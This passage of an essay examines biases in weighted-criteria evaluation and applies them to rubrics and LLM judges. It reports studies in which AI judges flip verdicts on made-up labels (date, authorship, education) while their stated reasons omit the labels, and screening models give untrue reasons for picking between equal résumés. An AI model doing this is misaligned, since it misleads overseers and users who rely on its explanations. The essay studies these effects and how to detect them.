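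In profiles that included both, environmental objectives had an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. The environmental branches also had more criteria, 5.7 on average against 3.1. This pattern is consistent with splitting bias, but most cases used hierarchical weighting, where the number of criteria under a heading doesn't directly affect the heading's weight. The researchers suggest other possible reasons, including the choice of stakeholders, few of whom would have had to pay for the projects.

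They found no evidence for the equalising bias, a tendency to give everything about the same weight. In 96 profiles from cases with two to four main headings, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5 percent of the profiles were close to equal. So people don't simply stop at equal weights, but they may still not move far enough away from them. A person whose real weights are 0.05 and 0.70 might well report 0.15 and 0.43.

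The weights people give can't settle that, because no one can observe a person's true weights. Marttunen and colleagues note this problem repeatedly, and it limits every study that only compares two ways of asking. If a branch gets 50 percent under one arrangement and 64 percent under another, at least one figure is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Marttunen and colleagues' sample is also limited, because they chose the cases partly for variety, Swiss and Finnish cases were overrepresented, and a single case could contribute up to 25 profiles. They could not test splitting bias, because that requires weights for differently divided versions of the same tree.

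Researchers can avoid the problem of true weights by setting a task with a right answer. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe an earlier experiment of this kind by Rezaei, who already knew the correct weights. People gave too much weight to the less important criteria and too little to the more important ones, whether they began with the least or most important. Insufficient adjustment from equal weights would produce this pattern, though estimating known quantities isn't quite the same as stating one's own preferences.

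### Correcting the weights

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, try to undo the effect mathematically. They assume that people start with equal weights at each branching of the tree and move only part of the way towards their real preferences. A simple version of the idea, for n criteria weighted together, is

stated weight = (1 − α) × 1/n + α × true weight

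where α is the share of the distance that the person covers. An analyst who knows α can solve the equation for the true weight.

In the suppliers example, suppose a buyer values the six original criteria equally, so that each half of security deserves a weight of 1/12. Shown seven criteria, a buyer who moves halfway from equal weights to these true weights would give about 0.113 to each half and 0.155 to each of the others. A would still win, but its lead would shrink from 0.33 to 0.10. B wins only if the buyer moves less than 30 percent of the way. Splitting one criterion therefore has less effect on people who think about their weights than on a formula that weights all criteria equally.

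Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility who weighted environmental and economic criteria for expanding the power system. Each employee weighted the criteria once hierarchically and once non-hierarchically, which allowed a useful comparison because a person's true weights should be the same in both. The results were consistent with insufficient adjustment. But the corrected weights are reliable only if the assumption behind them holds, and a single set of weights cannot distinguish someone who barely adjusted from someone who really considers all the criteria about equally important. An evaluator who could choose α freely would have another way to choose the weights.

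Other proposals change how the analyst asks for weights. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend hierarchical weighting as one remedy for splitting bias, along with asking for ratios between criteria instead of having people share out points. Some analysts hide the detailed criteria until people have weighted the headings. But Marttunen and colleagues found hierarchical weighting prone to the asymmetry bias. They recommend building trees with branches of similar size, looking for simplifications once there are more than 15 criteria, and directly comparing criteria on different branches. In the suppliers example with two headings, an analyst would ask whether security deserves twice the weight of price, so that a buyer who disagrees can spot the distortion.

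### Stretching the scale

An evaluator can change the verdict by rescaling the scores, even while keeping the criteria, weights and facts about the options the same. On the original scores, B beats A by 34 to 33 across the five criteria other than track record. The evaluator could instead rescale each criterion so that the worst supplier gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Criterion | Range of original scores | A | B | C |
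|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 to 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Delivery time | 5 to 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Security | 6 to 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Ease of use | 5 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Support | 6 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

A now wins 3 to 2.5, mainly because of support. A leads there by only one point, but that point is the whole range of support scores, so stretching makes it worth as much as B's 3-point lead on security.

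The algebra shows what went wrong. Let m be the lowest score on a criterion and R the range from lowest to highest. The stretched score is u = (v − m)/R, so the original contribution to the total is

wv = wm + (wR)u

The first term is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the order. To keep the verdict the same, the weight on the stretched scale must therefore be wR, the old weight multiplied by the range. For the five criteria, these weights are in the proportions 3, 2, 3, 3 and 1. With them, A gets 6 and B gets 7, which restores B's 1-point lead.

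A weight therefore has meaning only relative to a range. In the example, the original totals are right if the company values each point equally on every criterion, and the stretched totals are right if it values the full difference between the suppliers equally on every criterion. Only the company can say which it means. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (Steele, Carmel and colleagues, 2009) stresses that in any method based on a weighted average, the ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales if the weights stay fixed.

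Stretching scores to the best and worst bids also makes the verdict depend on who else has bid. Suppose a fourth supplier, D, scores 5 on price, 5 on delivery time, 6 on security, 5 on ease of use and 1 on support. D is the worst or joint worst on everything and gets 0 in total. But support now ranges from 1 to 7, so B's stretched score on it rises from 0 to 0.83, and B beats A by 3.33 to 3. Adding D could not have made B win if the other bids' scores had stayed fixed. An evaluator who controls the shortlist could therefore help B by inviting a hopeless bid. Setting the scale before any bids arrive, from the worst to the best result the company could accept, removes this opportunity.

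The company could also have repaired the verdict by giving support six times its former weight, because its range had grown from 1 to 6. People generally adjust their weights too little. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the range of outcomes and found that people changed their weights less than the theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when the researchers derived the weights by regression than when people stated the weight ratios directly. This range insensitivity may also help explain splitting bias, since each part of a divided criterion covers only some of the original difference and should get a correspondingly smaller weight.

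The results can be absurd. Marttunen and colleagues cite a wind farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point difference in public acceptance, from 4.5 to 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, seven times the weight of a 117 million euro difference in investment costs. In another case, a low weight on economic objectives put the most expensive alternative first, which surprised two of the people whose weights had produced that result.

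The weights people give depend on the question they are asked. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, report that asking how important one criterion is relative to another gives weights that hardly respond to the range. They regard such questions as meaningless and refuse to answer them. The usual alternative is swing weighting, where the analyst asks people to compare specific improvements. The company would consider whether going from 6 to 7 on support is worth as much as going from 5 to 8 on price. The improvement that matters most gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. These weights respond more to the range, but still less than they should.

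Tradeoff questions, which ask how much of one criterion a person would give up for a gain on another, have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues had 336 people compare apartments on three criteria and found that the resulting weights depended on whether the questions used the most or the least important criterion as the reference point. Using both reference points reduced the effect. So even with a careful procedure, an evaluator has some influence over which weights a person appears to hold.

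The choice of measure can also affect how much weight a criterion gets. A proxy is an indirect measure of what the buyer wants, such as the number of security certificates a supplier holds. In an experiment by Fischer and colleagues in 1987, people comparing ways to control pollution gave more weight to the level of emissions than to the level of illness, although emissions mattered only as a cause of illness. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise avoiding proxies or, failing that, modelling how the proxy affects the real objective and weighting the objective. An evaluator that replaced security with a count of certificates might therefore raise the criterion's weight as well as change the suppliers' scores.

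### Rubrics as weighted lists

Writing a rubric for an LLM judge can involve dividing, grouping and scaling criteria. In a checklist of pass-or-fail items with equal weights, the number of items on a theme acts as its weight. If a rubric for medical answers has one item on whether the dose is correct and four on tone, tone counts four times as much as the dose, though the rubric's writer may never have decided that it should. A kind answer with the wrong dose gets 80 percent, while a brusque answer with the right dose gets 20 percent.

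The common advice to divide rubrics into small, independently checkable units makes it more likely that whatever is easiest to itemise will get the most weight. Formatting breaks up easily into items such as headings, length and bullet points, while the soundness of an argument may end up as one item. A rubric writer can prevent this by first fixing a weight for each theme, then dividing it among that theme's items. The experiments on splitting bias all involved people, so they don't show whether a language model that assigns its own weights would adjust for the splitting in the same way.

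Pass-or-fail items also involve a choice of scale, because someone has to set the pass mark. The table shows how many of the original six criteria each supplier passes at four pass marks.

| Score needed to pass | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 6, C ties for first place, although no weighting of the original scores could put it there. A wins clearly at 7, ties with B at 8 and loses to B at 9. A low pass mark favours an option with no serious weaknesses, and a high one an option with one outstanding strength. An overseer who sees only ticks and crosses can't tell how close each decision was.

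Even the order in which a rubric lists its criteria can affect the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models score 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four. They rotated the criteria so that each one appeared equally often in every position, and found that a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80.

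A shift of 0.8 points doesn't necessarily change a verdict. If every answer's score on a criterion rises by that much, the ranking stays the same. The shift can change the verdict if it differs between answers, if an answer has to reach a fixed pass mark, or if the judge uses a different criteria order for each answer. The experiment measured average scores, so it doesn't show how often criteria order changes the winner. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues varied the order of the possible scores within a rubric, such as by listing 5 before 1, and the top-ranked answer changed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of those changes may have been between answers of almost equal quality.

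In that second test, some judges favoured scores listed first and others favoured those listed last. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging over several random orders worked better. Among the judges that improved, three orders gave about two thirds of the gain in agreement with human ratings that ten did. For the order of criteria, too, random shuffling did about as well as a carefully balanced rotation. The judges were small and mid-sized models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, so these shifts may be larger or smaller in the strongest current systems. An overseer can check any judge by shuffling its rubric and rerunning the comparison.

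## Choosing criteria after seeing the options

An evaluator can end up with skewed criteria without planning to, if it sees the options before deciding what matters.

### From a preference to a list of criteria

Suppose a manager reads the three suppliers' bids and prefers B, perhaps because B's presentation went well. A colleague then asks what the company should look for in a supplier. The manager thinks first of B's best features and lists security and ease of use, then adds price and delivery time because a purchasing list would look odd without them. B now leads A by 28 to 26, and the manager sees no reason to look for more criteria. If A had been ahead, the manager might have felt that something was missing and thought of support or track record.

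A manager who chooses the criteria after seeing the bids can favour one and still score them all honestly. In the more familiar kind of favouritism, a preference inflates the scores themselves.

Choosing criteria after seeing the options is most effective at steering a verdict when the options have different strengths, as A and B do. If A had been better than B on every existing criterion, the manager would have needed a new criterion or a false score to favor B.

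### Experiments on hiring

*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) examined whether people choose hiring criteria after seeing the applicant. In the first study, participants assessed a male or female applicant for police chief who was described as either streetwise or well educated. They rated the applicant's strengths and how much each strength mattered for the job. Participants rated the strengths of men and women with the same description similarly. But they rated education as more important when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it, and they did not adjust the criteria in a comparable way to favor the female applicant.

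The second study used a job that people associate with women, professor of women's studies, and participants shifted their criteria in favour of the female applicant. In the third study, some participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared.

The third study matters most for explaining the discrimination. If people had simply preferred men or scored them too generously, the bias should have remained when the criteria were fixed in advance. It disappeared, which suggests that shifting the criteria helped cause the discrimination and wasn't just an excuse added later. Committing in advance may instead have made people more careful in general, so the study is better evidence that the order of steps matters than of how people were thinking.

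A second group of experiments, six studies in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004), examined the reasons people give for employment and college admissions decisions. Some studies were about gender and others about race. Casuistry here means plausible but misleading reasoning in defence of a choice. People inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which let them appear unbiased to themselves and others.

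Payne and Cameron (2015), in *Divided Minds, Divided Morals*, describe one of these experiments, in which people chose a foreman for construction work. Two résumés stood out, one for education and the other for experience. The researchers decided at random which of these candidates was a man and which was a woman. Most people chose the man, and they cited education as their reason when he was the more educated candidate, but experience when he was the more experienced one.

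The experiment is in effect a label-swap test on people, because it swaps the genders and keeps the résumés the same. Education and experience are both good reasons to hire a foreman, so the pattern appears only when researchers compare groups who saw different versions. An employer can't make that comparison from a single hire.

According to Payne and Cameron, later studies in the series found that people who had reasoned this way remembered the criteria behind their decision less well. An auditor who interviews them afterwards may therefore get a sincere but inaccurate account.

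When people are asked to explain a choice they have already made, they may have thought of their reasons only when asked. Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006), in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, found that similar justifications also arose naturally while people were still evaluating the candidates. Participants' level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified it. Notes written during an evaluation therefore don't prove that the criteria came before the preference.

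These are laboratory studies from a period whose findings have often failed to replicate. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reports a replication of earlier work on how people rationalise gender discrimination in hiring. The replication was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and methods of analysis before collecting the data. They call it "semi-independent" because one of them, Uhlmann, was on the original team.

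They designed it to test motivated discrimination against three rival explanations. The first is that expectations about men and women change how people perceive a candidate. The second is that people with liberal views want to favour women. The third is that participants guess what the study is about. Those who realise it concerns sexism may choose the woman to look fair, which would make their choice weak evidence of how they would hire.

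The same article gives reason for caution about small early experiments. Tierney and colleagues retested three effects from research on work and morality, which Uhlmann also co-authored, with more than 5,000 people in four countries. One effect did not appear, and the other two appeared even in countries where the original theory predicted they would not. The hiring experiments are therefore better evidence that people can shift their criteria than of how often or how strongly they do so.

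People can shift their criteria to favour either group, as they did for the professor of women's studies, so an overseer who checks only for the expected bias could miss the opposite one. *REVERSAL*, an article on three larger replications of a famous study that had found bias against hiring women in science, reports a bias against men in all three. Those experiments didn't test whether people shift their criteria, but they show that the favoured group can change.

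### Labels that change an AI judge's verdict

LLM judges usually give a short reason with their verdict. Researchers have tested whether these reasons mention what changed the verdict, and these tests are the nearest parallel to the hiring experiments.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better of two texts with made-up labels. Some labels dated a text to 1950 or 2025, and others attributed it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. Both judges favoured texts labelled as new, and texts labelled as human over those labelled as machine-written. They explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

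A later, larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. It used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a collection taken from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark of creative writing. Each judge compared every pair twice in the same order, with only the labels exchanged, so any general preference for the first text affected both rounds equally. The researchers also set the judges to give their most likely output each time, to keep random variation out of the verdicts.

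The paper reports two measures. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of written reasons that explicitly mention the label. The paper describes the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels change places, but its tables report a difference between two percentages. For example, GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72 percent of the time when that answer had the "new" label and 42 percent when it had the "old" one, a shift of 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this figure, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed.

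The table gives the results on stories for two of the labels.

| Judge | Shift towards "new", in points | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated", in points | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
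| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Labelling one story as human-written and the other as machine-written produced shifts of 7 to 45 points. Gender produced shifts of about 6 points at most, in no consistent direction, and the effects of ethnicity were also small and mixed. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers.

Despite the paper's title, some judges mentioned the labels. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned education in 76 percent of its reasons and the date in 57 percent. Gemma 3 mentioned education in 58 percent and the date in 46 percent. But a mention did not reliably indicate influence. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons on those questions, although that label barely affected its choices. An overseer who searched the reasons for suspicious words would miss most of the date's influence on how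 stories were judged and raise false alarms about ethnicity.

Using a label could be justified, because a label can be evidence. If a judge can't check a medical claim, the word "expert" is some reason to trust the answer, and a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date. But the judge's explanation should then have mentioned the label. The instructions asked for a brief explanation, which has to leave things out, but it is hard to accept that as the reason Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned a date, since swapping the dates changed at least 71 of its 100 verdicts on stories.

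Neither study measured how a judge selects its criteria. They recorded verdicts and stated reasons, and a label can change both by changing either the scores or the criteria. A judge that always values originality might find a story more original when it has the "new" label. If the label changes the criteria, the judge might instead stress originality when the more original story has the "new" label, and coherence when the more coherent one does.

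Researchers could test whether a label affects a judge's scores or its criteria by comparing the judge's reasons for the same pair before and after swapping the labels. If the winner changes but the judge praises the winner's clarity both times, the label has affected its scores. If the judge instead praises one winner's depth and the other's brevity, the label has probably affected its criteria, as in the foreman experiment. Neither paper reports this comparison.

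Both papers also give the same shifts for GPT-4o's response to dates, so the second is not new confirmation for that model. The results show that an AI judge can give a respectable reason that leaves out what swayed it. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 are old models, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

### Reasons for choosing between equal résumés

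In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though these too have successors. To create pairs of candidates with a known right answer, the researchers took real job advertisements, extracted the required and preferred qualifications, and had language models write a résumé that met the requirements. They then added or removed one, two or three qualifications to make pairs with a clearly better candidate. For equal pairs, they reworded one résumé and added names, awards or memberships that suggested a different race or gender. They built 6,809 pairs in all.

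The models could choose a candidate or abstain. When the candidates differed by one qualification, the models chose the better candidate in 44 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model and on which system had written the résumés. When the candidates differed by three, the range was 73 to 99 percent. For most models, the great majority of errors were abstentions rather than choices of the weaker candidate.

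When given two equal candidates for a software engineering job, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained 99 percent of the time, GPT-5 98 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 95 percent. Smaller models abstained much less often, with Gemma 3 12B at 37 percent and Llama 3.1 8B at 18 percent.

Castleman and colleagues also read some of the reasons by hand. Sometimes a model correctly described the candidates as equally qualified, then gave an untrue reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when both résumés had similar formatting. They don't say how often this happened.

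The reasons had to be false or irrelevant because of how the pairs were designed. In an unequal pair, the better candidate has everything the other has and more, so the weaker one cannot win under any weighting of the job's qualifications. In an equal pair, every weighting gives a tie. To pick a winner between equals, a model therefore has to score something wrongly or use a criterion from outside the job description. "Better formatting" was outside the job description and was also scored wrongly.

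On a real shortlist, one candidate may have more education and the other more experience, as in the foreman experiment. A biased screener can then give a true and relevant reason for choosing either one. The study shows false justification in the setting where it is easiest to detect, but does not test whether the same models would switch between true justifications.

Many hiring systems don't let the model abstain. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equal candidates, the models tended to select white men least often, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. Employers can give a screener less reason to invent a difference by letting it report a tie.

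### Learning what matters from the options

An evaluator can learn what is worth caring about by looking at the options. Fixing the criteria first and refusing to change them later would therefore be a poor rule for many decisions, even though the hiring experiments might seem to support it.

Suppose the company reads the contracts and finds that A charges a large fee to export its data if it changes supplier, C charges a small fee, and B charges nothing. Nobody had thought about leaving, so the company adds ease of leaving as a seventh criterion and gives A 5 points, B 9 and C 7. B now wins with 48 points to A's 46 and C's 43. Ignoring the fees would be foolish, but to an outsider, adding the criterion looks just like steering towards B.

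People who build LLM judges know this problem well, and *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls it *criteria drift*. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write criteria for a model's outputs and compare automatic grades with their own. The nine practitioners in the study needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their ideas about the criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so they could not have written every criterion down at the start.

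This difficulty arises because people do not fully know what they want, so better models would not remove it. A developer may ask for short answers, read twenty of them, and realise that they leave out warnings. Forbidding the developer to revise the rubric would preserve the mistake.

An experienced buyer can also have a good reason for preferring B without yet being able to state it. Years of dealing with suppliers may have taught the buyer to notice signs of trouble in a bid. When this buyer looks for criteria that explain the preference, they may be putting real knowledge into words. So criteria found after the preference aren't necessarily a rationalisation.

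Adding a criterion late is learning rather than rationalising if the buyer would also have added it had it helped another option. Suppose A had offered free export and B had charged the large fee. Their scores on ease of leaving would be swapped, and A would win by 50 to 44. A buyer who had learned that leaving matters would still add the criterion, while one looking for reasons to choose B would treat A's free export as a pleasant detail and leave the list unchanged.

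A buyer can also learn from the bids and steer the verdict at the same time. A buyer who likes B may read its bid three times and A's only once, discover real advantages in B, and add them as criteria. The buyer would have added A's advantages too after noticing them, but the list still depends on which supplier the buyer favoured. Reading every bid with equal care and asking what the strongest case for each would be deals with this problem better than an appeal to be honest, because a buyer who treats every discovered criterion fairly can still miss others.

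An overseer can't see what a person would have done in the other case, but the history of revisions gives some evidence. If every new criterion helps B, suspicion is reasonable. If the additions were independent and each was equally likely to favour A or B, five in a row would favour B only once in 32 times. But such a run is weak evidence if B really is the better supplier in most respects, since honest criteria would also tend to favour it. A revision that hurts the evaluator's favourite is more informative, because a wish to help that option can't easily explain it.

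Later decisions provide another test. If the company has really learned to care about being able to leave a supplier, it will apply that criterion to its next purchase, even if a supplier it likes scores badly. The experienced buyer's criteria should also predict which new bids the buyer will prefer. If every new favourite needs a new set of criteria, the earlier sets probably didn't explain the buyer's preferences.

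The same reasoning applies to a developer who revises a rubric while grading. After adding the requirement for warnings, the developer should regrade all twenty answers, including those that passed before the change, so that the same standard applies to early and late answers. The developer should then test the revised rubric on answers that weren't used to write it. A developer who also knows which model wrote each answer can start by revising the rubric to reflect what they learned from grading and end up searching for one under which their preferred model wins.

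## When language models write or select the criteria

A language model can write poor criteria without favouring either option. An overseer who finds odd criteria in a rubric needs to know how common such mistakes are before suspecting that the model was steering the verdict.

### Model-written and human-written rubrics

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured these mistakes on 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. They kept pairs that were hard to judge, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each instruction, annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

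LLM judges then compared the answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human preference.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
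| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics than with their own, and most scored about 27 points higher. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the low scores reflect unusually misleading pairs rather than everyday comparisons.

The problem lay mainly in the criteria. On 100 of the pairs, people reached the right verdict 92 percent of the time with human rubrics and 61 percent with rubrics written by Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, the figures were 83 and 54 percent. Using human rubrics instead of Gemini's therefore raised accuracy by about 30 points, compared with 7 to 9 points for using a human judge instead of Gemini.

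Accuracy stayed roughly the same when extra computing power was used to have a model write up to 32 rubrics for each instruction or revise its rubric several times. But just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubrics raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy to 75.4 percent.

The models often left out criteria for whether the task was possible or the request acceptable. One user asked for Java code that would convert every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, another kind of database. The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering all cases was unrealistic and to state which ones it covered. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and assumed full coverage was possible, so the judge rejected the answer that admitted its limits as incomplete. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human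 annotators wanted the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric covered the arithmetic instead, and an answer that assumed a rate of 3 percent won.

The gap was widest on safety questions, where the right answer was often a refusal. On these questions, judges scored between 25 and 39 percent with model-written rubrics and at least 89 percent with human-written ones.

These omissions favor confident answers over cautious ones, but they aren't steering, because the judges wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone. The criteria would have been the same if the two answers had swapped places. A developer whose model tends to sound more certain than it should would still benefit from the omissions.

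### Counting missing and unsupported criteria

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics item by item. *Recall* is the share of the human criteria that the model's rubric includes. Their *hallucination rate* is the share of the model's criteria that match nothing in the human rubric.

Suppose the company's six original criteria for suppliers are the reference, and a model lists price, delivery time, security, local presence and ease of leaving. The list includes three of the six, so the model's recall is 50 percent. Two of its five criteria match nothing in the reference, so its hallucination rate is 40 percent. But ease of leaving may be the criterion the company discovered when it read the contracts, in which case the model's list includes a valid criterion that the reference lacks.

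Across five methods of generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26 to 54 percent and the hallucination rate from 54 to 76 percent. Two criteria matched only if they would accept or reject essentially the same answers, so a model that split security into data protection and access control could fail to match even though it had covered the subject. People checked 200 of the automatic matching decisions and agreed with 79 percent of them.

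The word "hallucination" makes the models sound worse than they were, because most of the unmatched criteria were probably relevant to the task, even if the annotators hadn't thought them essential. When Zhang and colleagues had another model rate how necessary each criterion was, it put 17.9 percent of the model-written criteria and 10.1 percent of the human-written ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements.

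Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, show how much such figures depend on how a match is defined. They compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics on 105 HealthBench questions. A combined measure of recall and precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was around 0.5 under one definition and as low as 0.1 under a stricter one.

They therefore compared the rubrics without matching their criteria. They had a model edit an answer until it met every item in one rubric, then scored the edited answer with the other. Answers edited to meet all of Qwen3.8-27B's criteria scored no higher on the physicians' rubrics, and those edited to meet all of Claude Opus 5's scored only slightly higher. However, edits that made an answer fail one rubric lowered its score on the other.

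A newer model's rubric may thus help detect when answers get worse but be a poor target for improving them. Improvements on the physicians' rubrics didn't reliably carry over to the models' rubrics either. This may be because the original answers, from GPT-5.6 Terra, already met most of the criteria the two kinds of rubric shared, so the criteria left to meet were mainly those found in only one.

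A model-written rubric can also sound more sophisticated than the human one while measuring something else. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a case from grading short school answers. The human rubric was based on how many scientific questions a student had raised and whether they varied, while the generated rubric emphasised depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. The generated rubric would not give the grades the exercise was designed to give, even though a teacher might well prefer it.

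### Narrowing the gap

Within months, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had almost closed the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics on RubricBench. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy was 59.0 percent with the model's own rubrics, 82.8 percent with the new method and 83.1 percent with human rubrics.

Their system learns its criteria from about 36,600 pairs of answers with recorded human preferences. A language model looks at each pair and proposes criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the rejected one. Training then assigns weights, looks for pairs that the criteria still get wrong, and adds new criteria to deal with them. The result is a bank of 1,024 criteria. For a new instruction, a small network picks six of these before the judge sees any answers, and the judge decides between answers a and b by the sign of

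F = Σᵢ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is how strongly the judge prefers a to b on criterion i, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ is its relevance to the instruction. This is the additive model's formula for the gap between two options, with each weight made up of wᵢ and αᵢ.

The rubric's accuracy depended heavily on those weights, falling from 82.8 to 64.3 percent when the researchers kept the same selected criteria but weighted them equally. An overseer who read only the list of six criteria would therefore miss most of what made the rubric better than an ordinary one.

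The system may have had an advantage here because its training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the collections behind RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with the tests, but the system could still have learned the general preferences of HelpSteer3's labellers. On three broader benchmarks, it averaged 87.2 percent, against 87.0 for the same judge with no rubric. The judge did worse with rubrics it wrote itself, averaging 78.5 percent.

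In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) tried to improve rubrics without human preference labels. Their method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds criteria for requirements the draft missed and removes misleading ones. They used the finished rubrics to rank answers from eight models and compared these rankings with those from expert rubrics. The average rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order every time, was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method.

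Rubricon reached only 59.8 percent on RubricBench, even excluding pairs whose scores were close, so it does not close the gap that Sun and colleagues nearly closed with human preferences.

Rubricon also shows that a sensible method for improving a rubric can involve steering by design. The method removes a criterion if the weaker model's answers pass it clearly more often than the stronger model's. In the main tests, GPT-5.1 both wrote the rubrics and supplied the "stronger" answers, while Llama 3.1 8B supplied the "weaker" ones. The rule is usually reasonable, because a criterion on which GPT-5.1 loses to a much smaller model is probably a bad one. But if the company applied the rule to its suppliers and treated A as the stronger one, it would delete security and ease of use, and A would then beat B on every remaining criterion. The rule becomes risky when the evaluator is wrong about which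 option is stronger, or when the options are close.

There is no sign that this harmed Rubricon's rankings, which covered models from several companies and agreed with the experts more closely than the rival methods did. Even so, Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

### What a human rubric establishes

RubricBench shows that judges using its human criteria reach the verdicts that people gave. The criteria are therefore good for those pairs, but they may be incomplete, and another list might work just as well or better.

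In the Support Vector Rubrics results, the learned criteria and the human criteria were almost equally accurate, but only one of the two gave the right verdict on 26.8 percent of the 1,147 pairs. Both were right on 798 pairs. If they had been right independently of each other, with the same overall accuracy, both would have been right on about 789. Knowing which pairs one set judged correctly was therefore of very little help in predicting which pairs the other would.

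When the researchers read the cases that only their system got right, they found faults in the human rubrics. For example, one verdict on a piece of fiction depended on whether it named a particular breakfast item. The learned criteria also had faults. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the system ranked a neat list of suggestions above the finished text because it had no criterion for whether the answer had done the task.

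Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more critical of human rubrics. They studied MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with criteria written by philosophers. Rubrics that three leading models wrote for the same dilemmas captured 84 to 89 percent of the human rubrics' content. Even in a sample chosen to favour the human rubrics, considerations found only in the models' rubrics were 2.26 times as numerous as those found only in the human ones. Forty-four percent of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the scores of models' answers by an average of 18.4 points.

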